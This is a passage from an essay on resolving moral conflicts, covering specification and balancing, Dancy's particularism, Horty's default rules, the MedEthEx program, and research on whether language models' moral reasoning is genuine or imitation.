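The philosopher Henry Richardson wanted to avoid balancing as far as possible, and in a 1990 article he proposed *specification*, which resolves a conflict by making one of the norms more precise. Beauchamp also uses specification, in the case of Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse a blood transfusion their child needs. Under his more precise norm, doctors must respect a parental refusal of treatment unless it amounts to child abuse or neglect or violates a right of the child. Refusing a needed transfusion is a form of neglect, so the parents' authority no longer conflicts with the child's welfare.

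DeMarco and Ford (2006), in *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation*, explain that Richardson sets a strict condition for specifying a norm, which is that every act that satisfies the new norm must also satisfy the old one. Beauchamp and Childress's specification of respect for autonomy, "follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant", probably fails this condition. An advance directive is a document in which people say what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Someone might change their mind and lose the capacity to decide before rewriting it. Following the directive would then satisfy the new norm but would not respect the patient's autonomy.

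Richardson objected that "balancing" is another name for intuition. If a doctor says that a patient's life outweighs his autonomy, her colleagues learn her conclusion but can't examine how she reached it. He wrote that balancing "tends to mask the real reasons at work" and provides "an excuse for laziness". He did accept balancing within a single principle, such as weighing the harms of an operation against its benefits under nonmaleficence.

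DeMarco and Ford reply that specification depends on the balancing it is meant to replace. Richardson's example is a severely malformed newborn whose parents ask doctors to stop feeding her. He narrows the norm against killing so that it protects, among others, human beings who could become self-conscious and "would not be better off dead". But deciding whether a child would be better off dead requires comparing her expected suffering with whatever good her life might contain.

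Another of his norms tells doctors to respect parents' reasonable choices as long as those choices respect the child's rights. The bioethicist Carson Strong applied it to a more detailed case, in which a newborn has trisomy 18, a serious chromosomal disorder, and a gullet that does not reach her stomach. She has a 10 per cent chance of surviving her first year. The norm doesn't settle whether she has a right to the surgery her parents are refusing. The answer seems to depend on comparing her prospects with her parents' wishes, which is the comparison the norm was supposed to make unnecessary.

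They also think specified norms hide too much. A norm does not include the argument that produced it, so a doctor who doubts the norm can't recover the considerations it overrode. Many of those considerations are matters of degree. A risk can be anything from negligible to near certain, and parents may refuse treatment for convenience or out of deep religious conviction. A norm has to draw a line somewhere along each of these scales.

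DeMarco and Ford answer the charge of laziness by distinguishing two forms of balancing. In *intuitive* balancing, people judge that one value matters more without giving reasons, while in *deliberative* balancing they give reasons. For example, someone might argue that parents' religious objection to a treatment matters less when their child will certainly die without it, the treatment is neither risky nor burdensome, and parents have a responsibility to protect their children. They should also make clear that the answer might be different if the treatment did less good or was harder to bear. Such an argument fits the definition of weighing used here, and a colleague could dispute any part of it.

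DeMarco and Ford doubt that balancing within a single principle is any safer than balancing between principles. The possible harms of brain surgery, for example, include death, changes in behaviour, loss of physical function and financial cost, which are at least as hard to compare with one another as a promise and a life.

DeMarco and Ford show that specification can't do without weighing, but not that specified norms are pointless. If the doctor adopts a norm about frightened patients, her colleagues can check whether she follows it with the next frightened patient. A judgement about one patient alone gives them less to check. The two sides are closer than they first appear, since DeMarco and Ford accept rules of thumb that come out of balancing, and Richardson objected to balancing without reasons.

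### Four ways from a list to a verdict

Adding up weights is only one way to get from considerations to a verdict, though people often take "balancing" to mean exactly that. Each of the following methods needs something that a support-or-oppose label doesn't supply.

One way to weigh considerations is to give each a number and add up the numbers on each side. The doctor might give 40 points to the patient's refusal as a reason to accept it and 100 points to his life as a reason not to, and conclude that she should try again. She has to measure both on the same scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* uses invented numbers of this kind but notes that philosophers disagree about whether reasons have precise numerical weights.

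It also describes a complication that arises when there are more than two options. A common principle is that an option is permissible if the reasons for it are not outweighed by the reasons for any alternative, taking the alternatives one at a time. The weight of a reason may then depend on the alternative. For example, respect for the patient's choice is a strong reason to accept his refusal rather than drug him secretly, but a much weaker reason to accept it rather than ask him again, because asking leaves the choice with him. Philosophers call such reasons *contrastive*. Giving this reason a single weight would be wrong for at least one of these comparisons.

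Under *strict priority*, the doctor ranks the considerations without giving them weights and lets the higher one decide, however slightly it is affected. If autonomy comes first and trying again to persuade the patient infringes it at all, she accepts his refusal. Avoiding a moment's unwanted persuasion then counts for more than saving his life. This isn't weighing by the definition used here, since no increase in what is at stake for his health can change the verdict.

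*Defeat.* Sometimes one fact cancels a reason rather than outweighing it. The encyclopedia's example is a coerced promise, which may give no reason to keep it. Suppose the patient is delirious with fever and thinks the antibiotic is poison. His refusal may then not be autonomous, in which case respect for autonomy gives the doctor no reason to accept it. Other facts only weaken a reason, as his fear of medicines may. The doctor needs to know which facts cancel or weaken which reasons, but a label only connects a consideration to an act. "Delirium" has no obvious label because it matters through its effect on the refusal.

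The difference between cancelling and outweighing a consideration also matters after the decision. If the doctor overrides a genuine refusal, she may owe the patient an apology, just as someone who breaks a promise to a friend in order to help at an accident owes the friend one. She owes no such apology if the refusal wasn't genuine.

Using *specification*, the doctor might narrow respect for autonomy to the norm "accept a competent patient's refusal when he understands what he is refusing and is not acting from panic". If the patient is panicking, the norm doesn't require her to accept his refusal, and the conflict disappears. But she needs to know what respect for autonomy requires in enough detail to narrow it, and she needs an argument for narrowing it there, neither of which she can get from the word "autonomy" with a label beside it.

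These methods respond differently when the facts change. In the table, the infection becomes minor and everything else stays the same.

| Method | What it needs besides labels | Effect of a minor infection |
|---|---|---|
| Adding weights | a size for each consideration | may change the verdict |
| Strict priority, autonomy first | a ranking | none |
| Defeat | which facts cancel or weaken which reasons | a cancelled refusal stays cancelled |
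| Specification | a more detailed norm and an argument for it | none, unless the norm mentions severity |

People can also combine them. A careful doctor would probably check whether the refusal is genuine before deciding how much weight to give it, since there is no point in weighing a reason that something else has cancelled.

### A program that learned to override a refusal

MedEthEx was an early attempt to have a program learn how to settle such conflicts. Anderson, Anderson and Armen, who come from computer science and philosophy, based it on Beauchamp and Childress's principles and describe it in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006). The program dealt with the doctor's choice here between accepting a competent patient's refusal of treatment and trying again to change his mind. The three relevant duties were autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence.

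Each option gets a score on each duty, from −2 for seriously violating it to +2 for satisfying it as fully as possible. The frightened patient's case might be scored like this, with numbers chosen here for illustration.

| Duty | Accept the refusal | Try again | Difference in favour of trying again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Nonmaleficence | −2 | +2 | +4 |
| Beneficence | −2 | +2 | +4 |

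Accepting the patient's decision scores only +1 on autonomy because his fear makes it less than fully autonomous. The program compared options by the differences between their scores on each duty. It looked for a rule that set minimum differences on the duties and agreed with ethicists' verdicts on sample cases. It learned from four of the eighteen possible cases, and the developers reported that its rule gave the answer ethicists agreed on for the other fourteen.

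Under the rule, a health care worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. The frightened patient's refusal meets both conditions, so the doctor should try again. If his refusal were fully autonomous, she should accept it even though he would probably die.

A plain sum of the scores gives a different answer in that second case. Accepting would score +2 on autonomy instead of +1, but the total would still favour trying again, by 5 instead of 6. The rule therefore specifies how much each duty counts against the others, which the scores alone do not. Under the rule, a small harm is enough to justify a challenge, but a small loss of benefit is not.

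By the definition used here, the rule weighs considerations when a refusal is not fully autonomous, because raising the harm from none to slight changes the verdict. It works more like strict priority when a refusal is fully autonomous, since no amount of harm on the scale then changes the verdict.

The eighteen verdicts also fit a weighted sum. Each level of harm counts as 2 points and each level of lost benefit as 1. A refusal counts as 7 points if it is fully autonomous and 1.5 if it is not, and it is challenged whenever the points for harm and lost benefit together exceed the points for the refusal. Harm and lost benefit each have two levels above zero, so they total at most 6, and a fully autonomous refusal always stands. A specified norm would fit equally well, since the rule already reads like one. As in Dawes's point about paramorphic models, the verdicts don't show which of these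 methods the ethicists were using, or whether they were all using the same one.

The success on fourteen new cases sounds impressive, but the range of cases was very small. Two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of lost benefit make eighteen combinations. Assume that more harm or more lost benefit never makes a challenge less appropriate. Four well-chosen verdicts then settle all of them:

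- accept a fully autonomous refusal even when harm and lost benefit are both severe, which settles nine cases;
- challenge a less autonomous refusal when there is slight harm and no lost benefit, which settles six;
- challenge it when there is no harm but severe lost benefit, which settles one;
- accept it when there is no harm and slight lost benefit, which settles the last two.

So the rule summarises past verdicts and extends them to new cases by assuming something about how harm and benefit behave. Formulating it was still an achievement. The developers thought the rule was implicit in ethicists' judgements but that nobody had stated it before, and a doctor who reads it learns something that a list of the three duties would not have told her. It may also be legitimate to use past verdicts to set weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes the philosopher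 John Horty's approach, in which precedents systematically shift the weights of the reasons in a new case.

But much of the moral judgement happens before the rule applies. Someone has to decide whether fear makes this refusal less than fully autonomous, and that decision settles whether the doctor should challenge it. The program also learned only from verdicts on which ethicists agreed, so it learned nothing from the cases that divide them, where doctors most need help. And if the doctor asks why slight harm justifies a challenge when a slight loss of benefit does not, the only answer available is the cases the program learned from. Ross could have answered that not injuring people is more binding than doing them good, and the doctor could have argued with him about that.

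## The view that considerations cannot be labelled one by one

Ross, Beauchamp and Childress, and MedEthEx settle conflicts between duties differently, but they all treat each duty as counting in a fixed direction. On their accounts, a promise always gives some reason to keep it, even when something else matters more. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies this. If he is right, the label "fidelity supports the act" may be correct in one case and wrong in another, and nobody can tell which by looking at fidelity alone.

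Dancy's *moral particularism*, set out most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), is the view that moral thought does not depend on a suitable supply of moral principles. His main support for it is *holism about reasons*, the claim that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or make no difference, in another. Chappell, reviewing the book in 2005, warns that particularism has to be more than the platitude that circumstances alter cases. Ross already accepted that circumstances can change the verdict on an act, and Dancy adds that they can also change what a single consideration contributes to that verdict.

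### Reasons that change direction

Suppose a woman borrows a book from a friend and then learns that he stole it from the library. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), Dancy held that in this case it gives her no reason at all to do so. A follower of Ross might say that the reason is still there but the library's claim outweighs it. That would imply that she owes her friend an apology for taking the book straight to the library, and it is hard to see why she would.

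*Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a seminar handout by the philosopher Selim Berker, collects this example with others from Dancy's work:

- Pleasure is usually a reason in favour of an act, but the pleasure that Little Joe gets from squashing worms is a reason against his doing it.
- Causing pain is usually a reason against an act, but if every right act pained Satan, that would be no reason to avoid right acts.
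- If an author has already published two papers on a topic in a journal, that may be a reason both for and against the editor's accepting a third.

Dancy gives another example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. A law against an act is usually a reason not to do it, but when the law intrudes on private life, it can be a reason to do the act in protest.

The stolen book is a better example than Joe and the worms. A utilitarian can say that Joe's pleasure does count in favour of squashing the worms, and that people dislike what it reveals about him. That kind of explanation works much less well for the stolen book.

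Dancy also argues from non-moral examples. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Similarly, a metaphor may improve one poem and spoil another. Dancy finds it incredible that moral reasons should have a different logic from these other reasons, especially as nobody has managed to say which reasons are the moral ones. Berker questions in a handout whether the drug example is typical. It is much more controversial that whatever gives people reason to believe that one and two make three could count against believing it in other circumstances.

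The examples therefore give more support to the claim that some reasons change direction than to the claim that all of them can. According to a review in the TLS, Dancy's official claim is only that the logic of reasons allows them to vary from context to context; it is a further claim that they actually do. Even this modest claim means that a consideration's label in a previous case is not enough to establish its label in this one.

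Ross thought people could see from a single promise that promising to do something is in itself a reason to do it. Dancy asks what they could see in one case that tells them about all the others. The usual answer is that a feature is relevant if it would decide the matter when nothing else was relevant, which is close to Ross's definition of a prima facie duty. Dancy replies that this is true of any feature. Imagining an act with only one feature does not help either, since no act could be kind and nothing else. He compares imagining such an act to judging a footballer's contribution to today's win by asking how the match would have gone with no other players on the field.

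### Facts that affect other reasons

Dancy accepts that when a feature counts for an action in one case and against it in another, something must explain the change. He explains it by saying that facts can affect a reason without being reasons themselves. Several of the examples below come from his *Ethics Without Principles*, as quoted in Vorobej's *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance* (2012).

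| Role | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Favourer | supports an act | She is in trouble and needs help |
| Enabler | allows another fact to be a reason | He did not make the promise under duress |
| Disabler | stops another fact from being a reason | The friend stole the book he lent |
| Intensifier | strengthens another reason | Nobody else is around to help her |
| Attenuator | weakens another reason | Her trouble is all her own fault |

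There are also *disfavourers*, which count against an act, and Berker suggests adding *flippers*, which turn a reason for an act into a reason against it. In Marshall's interview *ethics without principles*, Dancy describes something like a flipper. Finding the gun in the butler's cupboard is a reason to think the butler guilty, but it becomes a reason to think him innocent if someone seems to have meant the gun to be found there.

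The distinction between favourers and enablers matters most to Dancy's argument. If a man freely promises to help a neighbour, his promise is a favourer, which is a reason to help her. The absence of duress is an enabler, which allows the promise to count as a reason but is not itself another reason to help her. Dancy compares enablers to backstage staff, who make it possible for the actors to perform but do not act.

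A support-or-oppose label cannot record these distinctions. It cannot show, for example, that the patient's delirium in the antibiotic case was a disabler. If a model lists "she needs help" and "nobody else is around", it will probably label both as supporting the act. A reader would then think there were two reasons to help, when there is one reason and a fact that makes it stronger. If she did not need help, the fact that nobody else was around would not be a reason to help. Enablers are likely to be left off the list, since few people think to mention the absence of duress when they consider an ordinary promise.

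Not everyone accepts Dancy's classification. Vorobej thinks two roles are enough, favouring and *supplementing*. One fact supplements another if it is irrelevant by itself but strengthens the support that the other gives. An attenuator is also irrelevant by itself, but it weakens that support. On one of the two readings Vorobej allows, the absence of duress strengthens the case for keeping a promise by ruling out one way the promise could fail to bind. *Particularism and Supervenience* gives a pragmatic account of the distinction between the features that make an act right and those that enable them to do so.

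Neither proposal justifies labelling considerations one by one, because a supplementing fact still matters only through another fact. But this is a defect in the format, and it could be fixed by letting an entry point to another entry as well as to the act. "Nobody else is around" would then be labelled "strengthens the reason given by her need". Someone would still have to work out which entries to connect.

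### The additive fallacy

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In 1975 James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die cannot make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

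Shelly Kagan's *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) named the mistake in such arguments. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) explains that Kagan thought arguments like Rachels's depend on an unstated assumption that values add. If values do add, a factor that makes no moral difference in the case of the drowned cousins makes no difference in any other case. Without that assumption, killing might be no worse than letting die when both men are murderous, but still be worse in a hospital.

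An extorted promise shows why the assumption can fail. Suppose a bully threatens a man until he promises to take a walk on Sunday. The bully then leaves the country for good, so the man has nothing more to fear, and he has no other reason to walk or to stay at home. Suppose also that an ordinary promise has a strength of 10 and that Dancy is right that a promise made under duress has none.

| Promise | Threat | Actual reason to take the walk | Sum of separate weights | Sum with an interaction term |
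|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | **−10** | 0 |

If weights add, the promise must count +10 to give the right answer when there is no threat, and the threat must count −10 to cancel it when the bully extorts the promise. But this gives the wrong answer in the last row, where the man refused to promise anything, because the threat would then be a reason against taking a walk on Sunday, and it plainly isn't one.

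Adjusting the weights does not help. Even if the sum can start from a number other than zero, the closest overall fit is wrong by 2.5 in every row. It would still rank the ordinary promise as the strongest reason to walk, so it could look quite accurate on a rough test. The *interaction term* in the last column is a number added to the sum only when both features are present. With it, the promise counts +10, the threat counts 0, and the two together add a further −10.

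Dancy would object to the numbers because he thinks there is no unit for measuring reasons. But the argument depends only on the promise making a difference when the threat is absent and no difference when it is present.

An additive model can accommodate all this if it is free to choose what to add. Brown discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when they are vicious. That is impossible if the value of two facts together is always the sum of their separate values:

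v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

Brown points out that this rule is absurd for a different reason. "X and X" is the same fact as X, so the rule makes the value of X equal to twice itself, and everything has a value of zero. The rule counts whatever two facts have in common twice, much as Kaleido's sum counts honesty twice if it appears as both a value and a duty. Brown's corrected rule is

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

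Here "not-X or Y" is what remains of "X and Y" once X has been counted. This version is consistent with the view about happiness, and Brown argues that it places almost no constraint on the values of whole situations. The table gives a similar result, because a starting number, a weight for the promise, a weight for the threat and an interaction term make four numbers, which can fit any values for the four cases. Saying that reasons add up therefore tells us very little, unless one also says that each reason on the list keeps its own weight whatever else is present.

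Adding a term for every combination is also impractical. Kaleido's lists typically have eight items, which make 247 combinations of two or more, including 28 pairs. The items in most of these combinations presumably don't interact, but someone has to judge which ones do.

### What the objection means for a labelled list

This objection only partly applies to Kaleido, because its labels can change with the context, as they did in the examples about kissing Marco. The description can therefore serve the same purpose as the interaction term. Given "taking a walk because one promised to", Kaleido can label fidelity as supporting the walk. If the description also includes the fact that a bully extorted the promise, Kaleido can change that label or score fidelity as irrelevant.

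The decision rule is more exposed to this objection, because no item in its sum can alter the force of another. Suppose "freedom from coercion" appears as an item opposing the walk. The rule subtracts something for that item even if the threat has already changed the label on fidelity, so the same threat may count twice. If a user adds the item without changing the description, fidelity contributes as much as it did before, and the threat counts as a separate reason against the walk when it should only cancel the reason the promise gave for it.

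A particularist doesn't object to labels as such. Dancy thinks people must judge how a feature counts in the case at hand, and a label that Kaleido computes separately for each case at least has the right form for that judgment. But the label doesn't explain why the feature counts that way. Even the label "either" doesn't identify what determines whether the feature counts for or against.

Dancy also has a use for lists drawn from experience. He thinks an experienced person knows a range of ways in which a feature can matter, and so knows what to look for. If cruelty mattered in an earlier case, it is reasonable to think it might matter in this one, but a mistake to conclude that it must, or that it must matter in the same way. Dancy therefore treats the general truths that Ross thought certain as closer to reminders. People who disagree about a case can still argue by comparing it with simpler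 ones, though neither side can force the other to agree. A list of values is useful at the start of such an argument, as a set of things to check.

### Replies from defenders of principles

One reply to Dancy is that he describes the reasons incompletely. On this view, the full reason to keep a promise is "I freely promised", which counts in favour of the act every time, and the full reason to return the book is that she borrowed it from its rightful owner. What Dancy calls enablers and disablers become parts of one larger reason. Philosophers including Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz have proposed views of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016).

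Dancy objects that the additions have no obvious stopping point. A free promise to do something immoral may give no reason to do it, so the description needs another clause. It may need yet another to cover someone who has freely promised not to keep their next three promises. Even a complete description, in his view, would only guarantee that it contained a reason, and that reason would still be the promise itself. Berker replies that it is hard to think of more than three or four enablers for any of Dancy's cases, so the descriptions may stay short enough to use. This seems a fair answer for promises, but it doesn't help a list whose entries are single words, since "fidelity" contains none of the detail needed to make it always count in the same direction.

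Other defenders accept that most reasons vary from case to case, but look for a fixed core. Dancy's son Hugh might expect him in London, for example. Hugh's expectation is not always a reason to go, and when it is, that may be because Dancy promised. The fixed core is then Ross's basic duties, such as keeping promises. Crisp finds the core in the virtues, so that an act's being generous, honest or just always counts in its favour. Dancy replies that it may be considerate to wipe the sweat from a torturer's brow as he works, but that is no reason to do it. The example seems to show that being considerate does not always count in an act's favour, but it is less clear that a similar example could show the same about justice.

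In *Particularism and Moral Theory*, a pair of papers with Richard Holton, Garrett Cullity defends the middle position that some descriptive considerations vary in direction while others do not. This would suit a labelled list fairly well, since some labels could stay fixed and the rest would need checking in each case. But Cullity notes that defenders of this position can't argue from a holism about all reasons, because they have allowed exceptions to it. Dancy himself allows that some features have a default direction. Pain, for example, is bad unless something explains why it isn't, and when it is bad, its badness needs no further explanation.

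Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism for the sake of argument but deny that particularism follows. They point out that Kant arguably thought happiness varies in the way Dancy describes. On this view, happiness counts in favour of an act when pursuing it is consistent with the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, and otherwise counts for nothing. Whether it counts therefore varies according to a rule. The table for the Sunday walk is similar, because "a promise is a reason to act unless someone extorted it by threat" is a general principle about a reason that applies in some cases and not in others.

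Dancy told Marshall that McKeever and Ridge had persuaded him, and that he lost one of his favourite arguments as a result. He kept his conclusion and looked for another argument for it. In *Ethics Without Principles* he argued that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". His opponents reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good just is being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that pleasure is good except when it is malicious. McKeever and Ridge also argue that a wise person could not judge new cases reliably unless a limited number of reasons, enablers and disablers behaved in regular ways. This is a serious challenge, but it assumes that wise people are reliable across the full range of new cases.

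John Horty has shown how general rules can produce this behaviour without giving every fact a weight. He uses *default logic*, a formal system for rules that hold unless something defeats them. In his account, a fact is a reason when it triggers a default rule that nothing has excluded, and some rules exclude others. The Sunday walk needs two rules:

1. If someone has promised to do something, conclude by default that they should do it.
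2. If someone else used a threat to get the promise, exclude rule 1.

Rule 1 supports the walk when the promise is ordinary, but when the promise is extorted, rule 2 excludes rule 1 and nothing supports the walk. If there is a threat but no promise, neither rule counts for or against walking. The rules give the right answer in all four rows of the table without assigning the threat a weight. The red and blue drug needs one more rule, which concludes that a thing is blue if it looks red to someone who has taken the drug.

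Horty's approach answers the claim that only unaided judgement can cope with holism. A particularist can still say that nobody will ever finish writing the rules, but even an incomplete set shows which facts defeat which reasons, and another person can examine or correct it. Including even a few such rules would make a labelled list much more informative.

Another difficulty for particularists is Berker's argument, described in the encyclopedia's survey of the debate, that Dancy cannot say what "supports" means. Particularists hold that the same consideration can count for an action in one case and against it in another, and that no finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict. Berker thinks that, without such a formula, "counting in favour" is an empty metaphor. If he is right, particularists who criticise a model's labels have trouble explaining what a correct label would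 be.

### Guarini's neural networks

Dancy had suggested that neural networks might help explain how people could learn to judge moral cases without principles. A neural network learns by adjusting many internal numbers until its outputs match the answers in a set of examples. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, explored the suggestion in work published in 2006. He trained small networks to classify acts as morally acceptable or unacceptable without giving them any moral principles.

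Guarini concluded that a system could classify some cases in this way, and that the result was not trivial. But people also revise their classifications, and he thought principles explained this better. Take someone who believes that killing is always worse than letting die and then hears about Rachels's two cousins. To decide whether to change their mind, they have to identify how the cases differ and ask whether a difference of that kind matters. Guarini thought particularists underestimate the role of principles here. He meant *contributory* principles, which specify what counts for or against an act without settling the verdict. Kagan's warning applies to this procedure too, because a difference that doesn't matter in the cousins' case may matter in others.

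In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini added that Dancy's view has trouble explaining why some cases resemble each other more than others. When people argue from one case to another, they compare the cases in several respects at once. A contributory principle that is short and simple enough to grasp as a whole can state one of those respects. For example, "Breaking a promise counts against an act" identifies promise-breaking as one way two cases can be alike.

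Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, examined the "similarity space" in which a trained network arranges cases internally. He interpreted this space as structured by implicit reasons, although the network could not represent those reasons or offer them to itself or anyone else. The absence of written principles from a system's training is therefore poor evidence that its judgements follow no general pattern. But the structure of the space is not evidence that the system reasons from principles, since the contributory principles are Guarini's interpretation of it. He suggested that a higher-level process could use the space to reason from one case to another. This would be closer to the arguments Dancy describes, in which people defend a judgement by pointing to a simpler case, but Guarini's network, which was trained to classify cases,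 could not do it alone.

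## The view that a model's list is imitation

Guarini's network classified acts but could not give reasons for its classifications. Language models raise the opposite worry, because they produce reasons easily and it is hard to know whether any moral reasoning produced them. When asked about a white lie, a model may list honesty and a friend's feelings because they matter in the case, or because people who write about white lies usually mention both.

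Julia Haas, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, and colleagues set out this worry in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for the right reasons. The terms come from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language (competence) from their use of it on a particular occasion (performance). Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that people often cite competence to explain performance. For example, someone who speaks fluent French for an hour almost certainly knows French. A fluent moral answer from a model doesn't support the same inference, since the model might have produced it without moral competence.

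Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham and one of Haas's co-authors, explained the distinction to his university's news service, the UAB Reporter (2026): "You can perform well but not understand." Okdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish press account of the paper, compares this to a student who copies the right answer from a neighbour in an exam but may get the next one wrong if the neighbour isn't there. May and his co-authors have a similar concern about whether a model will go on giving acceptable answers when people use it on a large scale, and they think competence is likely to be the best evidence that it will.

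### The facsimile problem

It is difficult to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues call this obstacle to testing for competence the *facsimile problem*. A labelled list is especially easy to reproduce. Kaleido's training data included many situations about lying to friends, so the model could produce a good list for the friend's haircut by staying close to those examples.

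Readers can't tell from the prose whether a model's list is imitation. In experiments that Google DeepMind lists under the title *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or a model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time. They showed no overall preference for the human justifications, but they were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed a model had written it, and that belief is a poor basis for judging the reasoning.

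Most formal evaluations don't settle the question either. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found in *Beyond Verdicts* that these evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements. Some researchers also assess models' justifications, but according to *Position* (2026), a later paper that discusses this survey, they typically check for things like consistency and invented facts, or ask for subjective ratings, without testing whether the reasoning supports the decision.

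The facsimile problem is a claim about evidence, weaker than the claim that models do not reason morally. Ignacio Cofone, a legal scholar at Oxford, makes the stronger claim in IBM's *The AI ethics illusion*, saying that "what we are seeing is not moral reasoning." He argues that language models generate the most plausible continuation of a prompt, given the statistical structure of the text they learned from. This describes the task accurately but leaves open what a model must learn to do it well. May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be, and he wants tests that could show it.

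An earlier version of the objection concerned Delphi, the model whose demo supplied the situations for Kaleido's training data. Delphi's developers had called it a model of descriptive ethics, which records what people judge right and wrong. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Zeerak Talat and colleagues replied that it was an inconsistent model of normative ethics, which concerns what people ought to do. They also objected to averaging over individual judgements. Suppose half of a group thinks lying to the friend is seriously wrong because she asked for frankness, and the other half thinks the lie is kind and perfectly all right. The average judgement is that the lie is somewhat wrong, which nobody in the group believes and neither side's reasons support.

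A list avoids this problem because it keeps honesty and the friend's feelings as separate items. But Talat and colleagues also made a more general objection, taken from the scholar Mike Ananny, that ethical inquiry is "not a test to be passed or a culture to be interrogated". On that view, a system that reports which values people tend to mention has only collected material for the inquiry.

### Tests that an imitator should fail

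Haas and colleagues propose *adversarial* tests, which use unfamiliar cases that a model relying on familiar patterns would tend to get wrong. In their best-known example, a man donates sperm so that his infertile son and the son's wife can have a child. The child would be the son's biological half-sibling, so the case superficially resembles incest, but the usual objections to incest mostly don't apply. A model that condemns the donation as incest has probably reacted to words it associates with a taboo.

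*Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Moore and Gottlieb, turns the example into a contrasting pair. In one version, the husband's father donates through a licensed clinic, with everyone's consent and full disclosure. In the other, he insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. A competent reasoner should treat these very differently, but a model that only reacted to the phrase "sexual intercourse" would too. The two versions differ at once in the method, the secrecy and the pressure on the wife. A third version, in which the father donates through the clinic but the couple's doctor helps to hide it from the husband, would be more informative. The deception is still a serious objection, and a model that had only learned to react to the sex would miss it.

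Passing an adversarial test rules out one kind of imitation, but to confirm competence, a tester also has to find that the model's answer changes when a morally relevant detail changes and stays the same when an irrelevant one does. According to Okdiario, Haas and colleagues want families of cases that differ in a single detail, such as a person's age, how much harm a mistake would do or the relationship between the people involved. May's example of a relevant detail is that a lie to one's spouse is part of planning a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday is irrelevant. The format of the question is also irrelevant, yet the paper cites a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a set of options or reply briefly in their own words.

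The tester has to decide in advance which details are relevant, and Dancy would say that any detail could be. For example, the day of the week matters if the friend has a job interview on Tuesday and could still have her hair recut on Monday. Building the test therefore takes moral judgement, though usually not much.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tried to keep that judgement to a minimum. They gave nine leading models three dilemmas in which the model acts as an agent for a company. In one of them, it monitors an industrial plant, detects a chemical leak and must either intervene at once or obey an instruction to wait for legal review. The researchers treated either choice as defensible and checked four things:

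- whether the choice stays the same when they reword the scenario;
- whether it moves in only one direction, if it moves at all, as the stakes rise;
- whether the model chooses the same way on repeated runs;
- whether it takes the better option when everyone affected prefers that option and the relevant authority permits it.

The researchers wrote five versions of each dilemma at each of five levels of seriousness and ran each combination 100 times. No model met the conditions across all three dilemmas. In one case, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points, so nobody could say that the leak's seriousness, or any other consideration in the description, had settled the choice. But this was the largest shift they found, and it came from forced choices under time pressure, so it doesn't show that wording has anything like this effect on moral answers in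 general.

Consistency would not show competence either. A model that always waited for a human would pass the first three checks without considering the leak. Only the fourth could detect this, because in some versions of the scenario the model has permission to intervene and everyone clearly wants it to.

### What an accurate list leaves out

Even if every item on a model's list is relevant and every label is right, it can be unclear whether the model understands why the act is wrong. Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a demanding account of such understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), where she distinguishes it from merely knowing why. Suppose a trustworthy person tells someone that it would be wrong to lie to a friend about her haircut because she was promised frankness. The listener now knows that the lie would be wrong and why, but might not know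 whether the same reason applies to lying about the friend's business plan, or whether it still applies if she changes her mind and asks for reassurance.

Hills holds that understanding requires grasping how the reason supports the conclusion, and that this grasp consists of six abilities. The table applies them to the friend's case, assuming that the lie is wrong because of the promise.

| Ability | In the friend's case | Could a labelled list show it? |
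|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | see the point when another person cites the promise | no |
| Explain in one's own words | say why the promise matters | only if each item has an explanation |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | go from the promise to "don't lie" | no, because the list has no verdict |
| Draw the conclusion in a similar case | do the same for the business plan | no, for the same reason |
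| Give the right reason for a conclusion | told that the lie is wrong, cite the promise | partly |
| Give the right reason in a similar case | do the same for the business plan | partly, with a second list |

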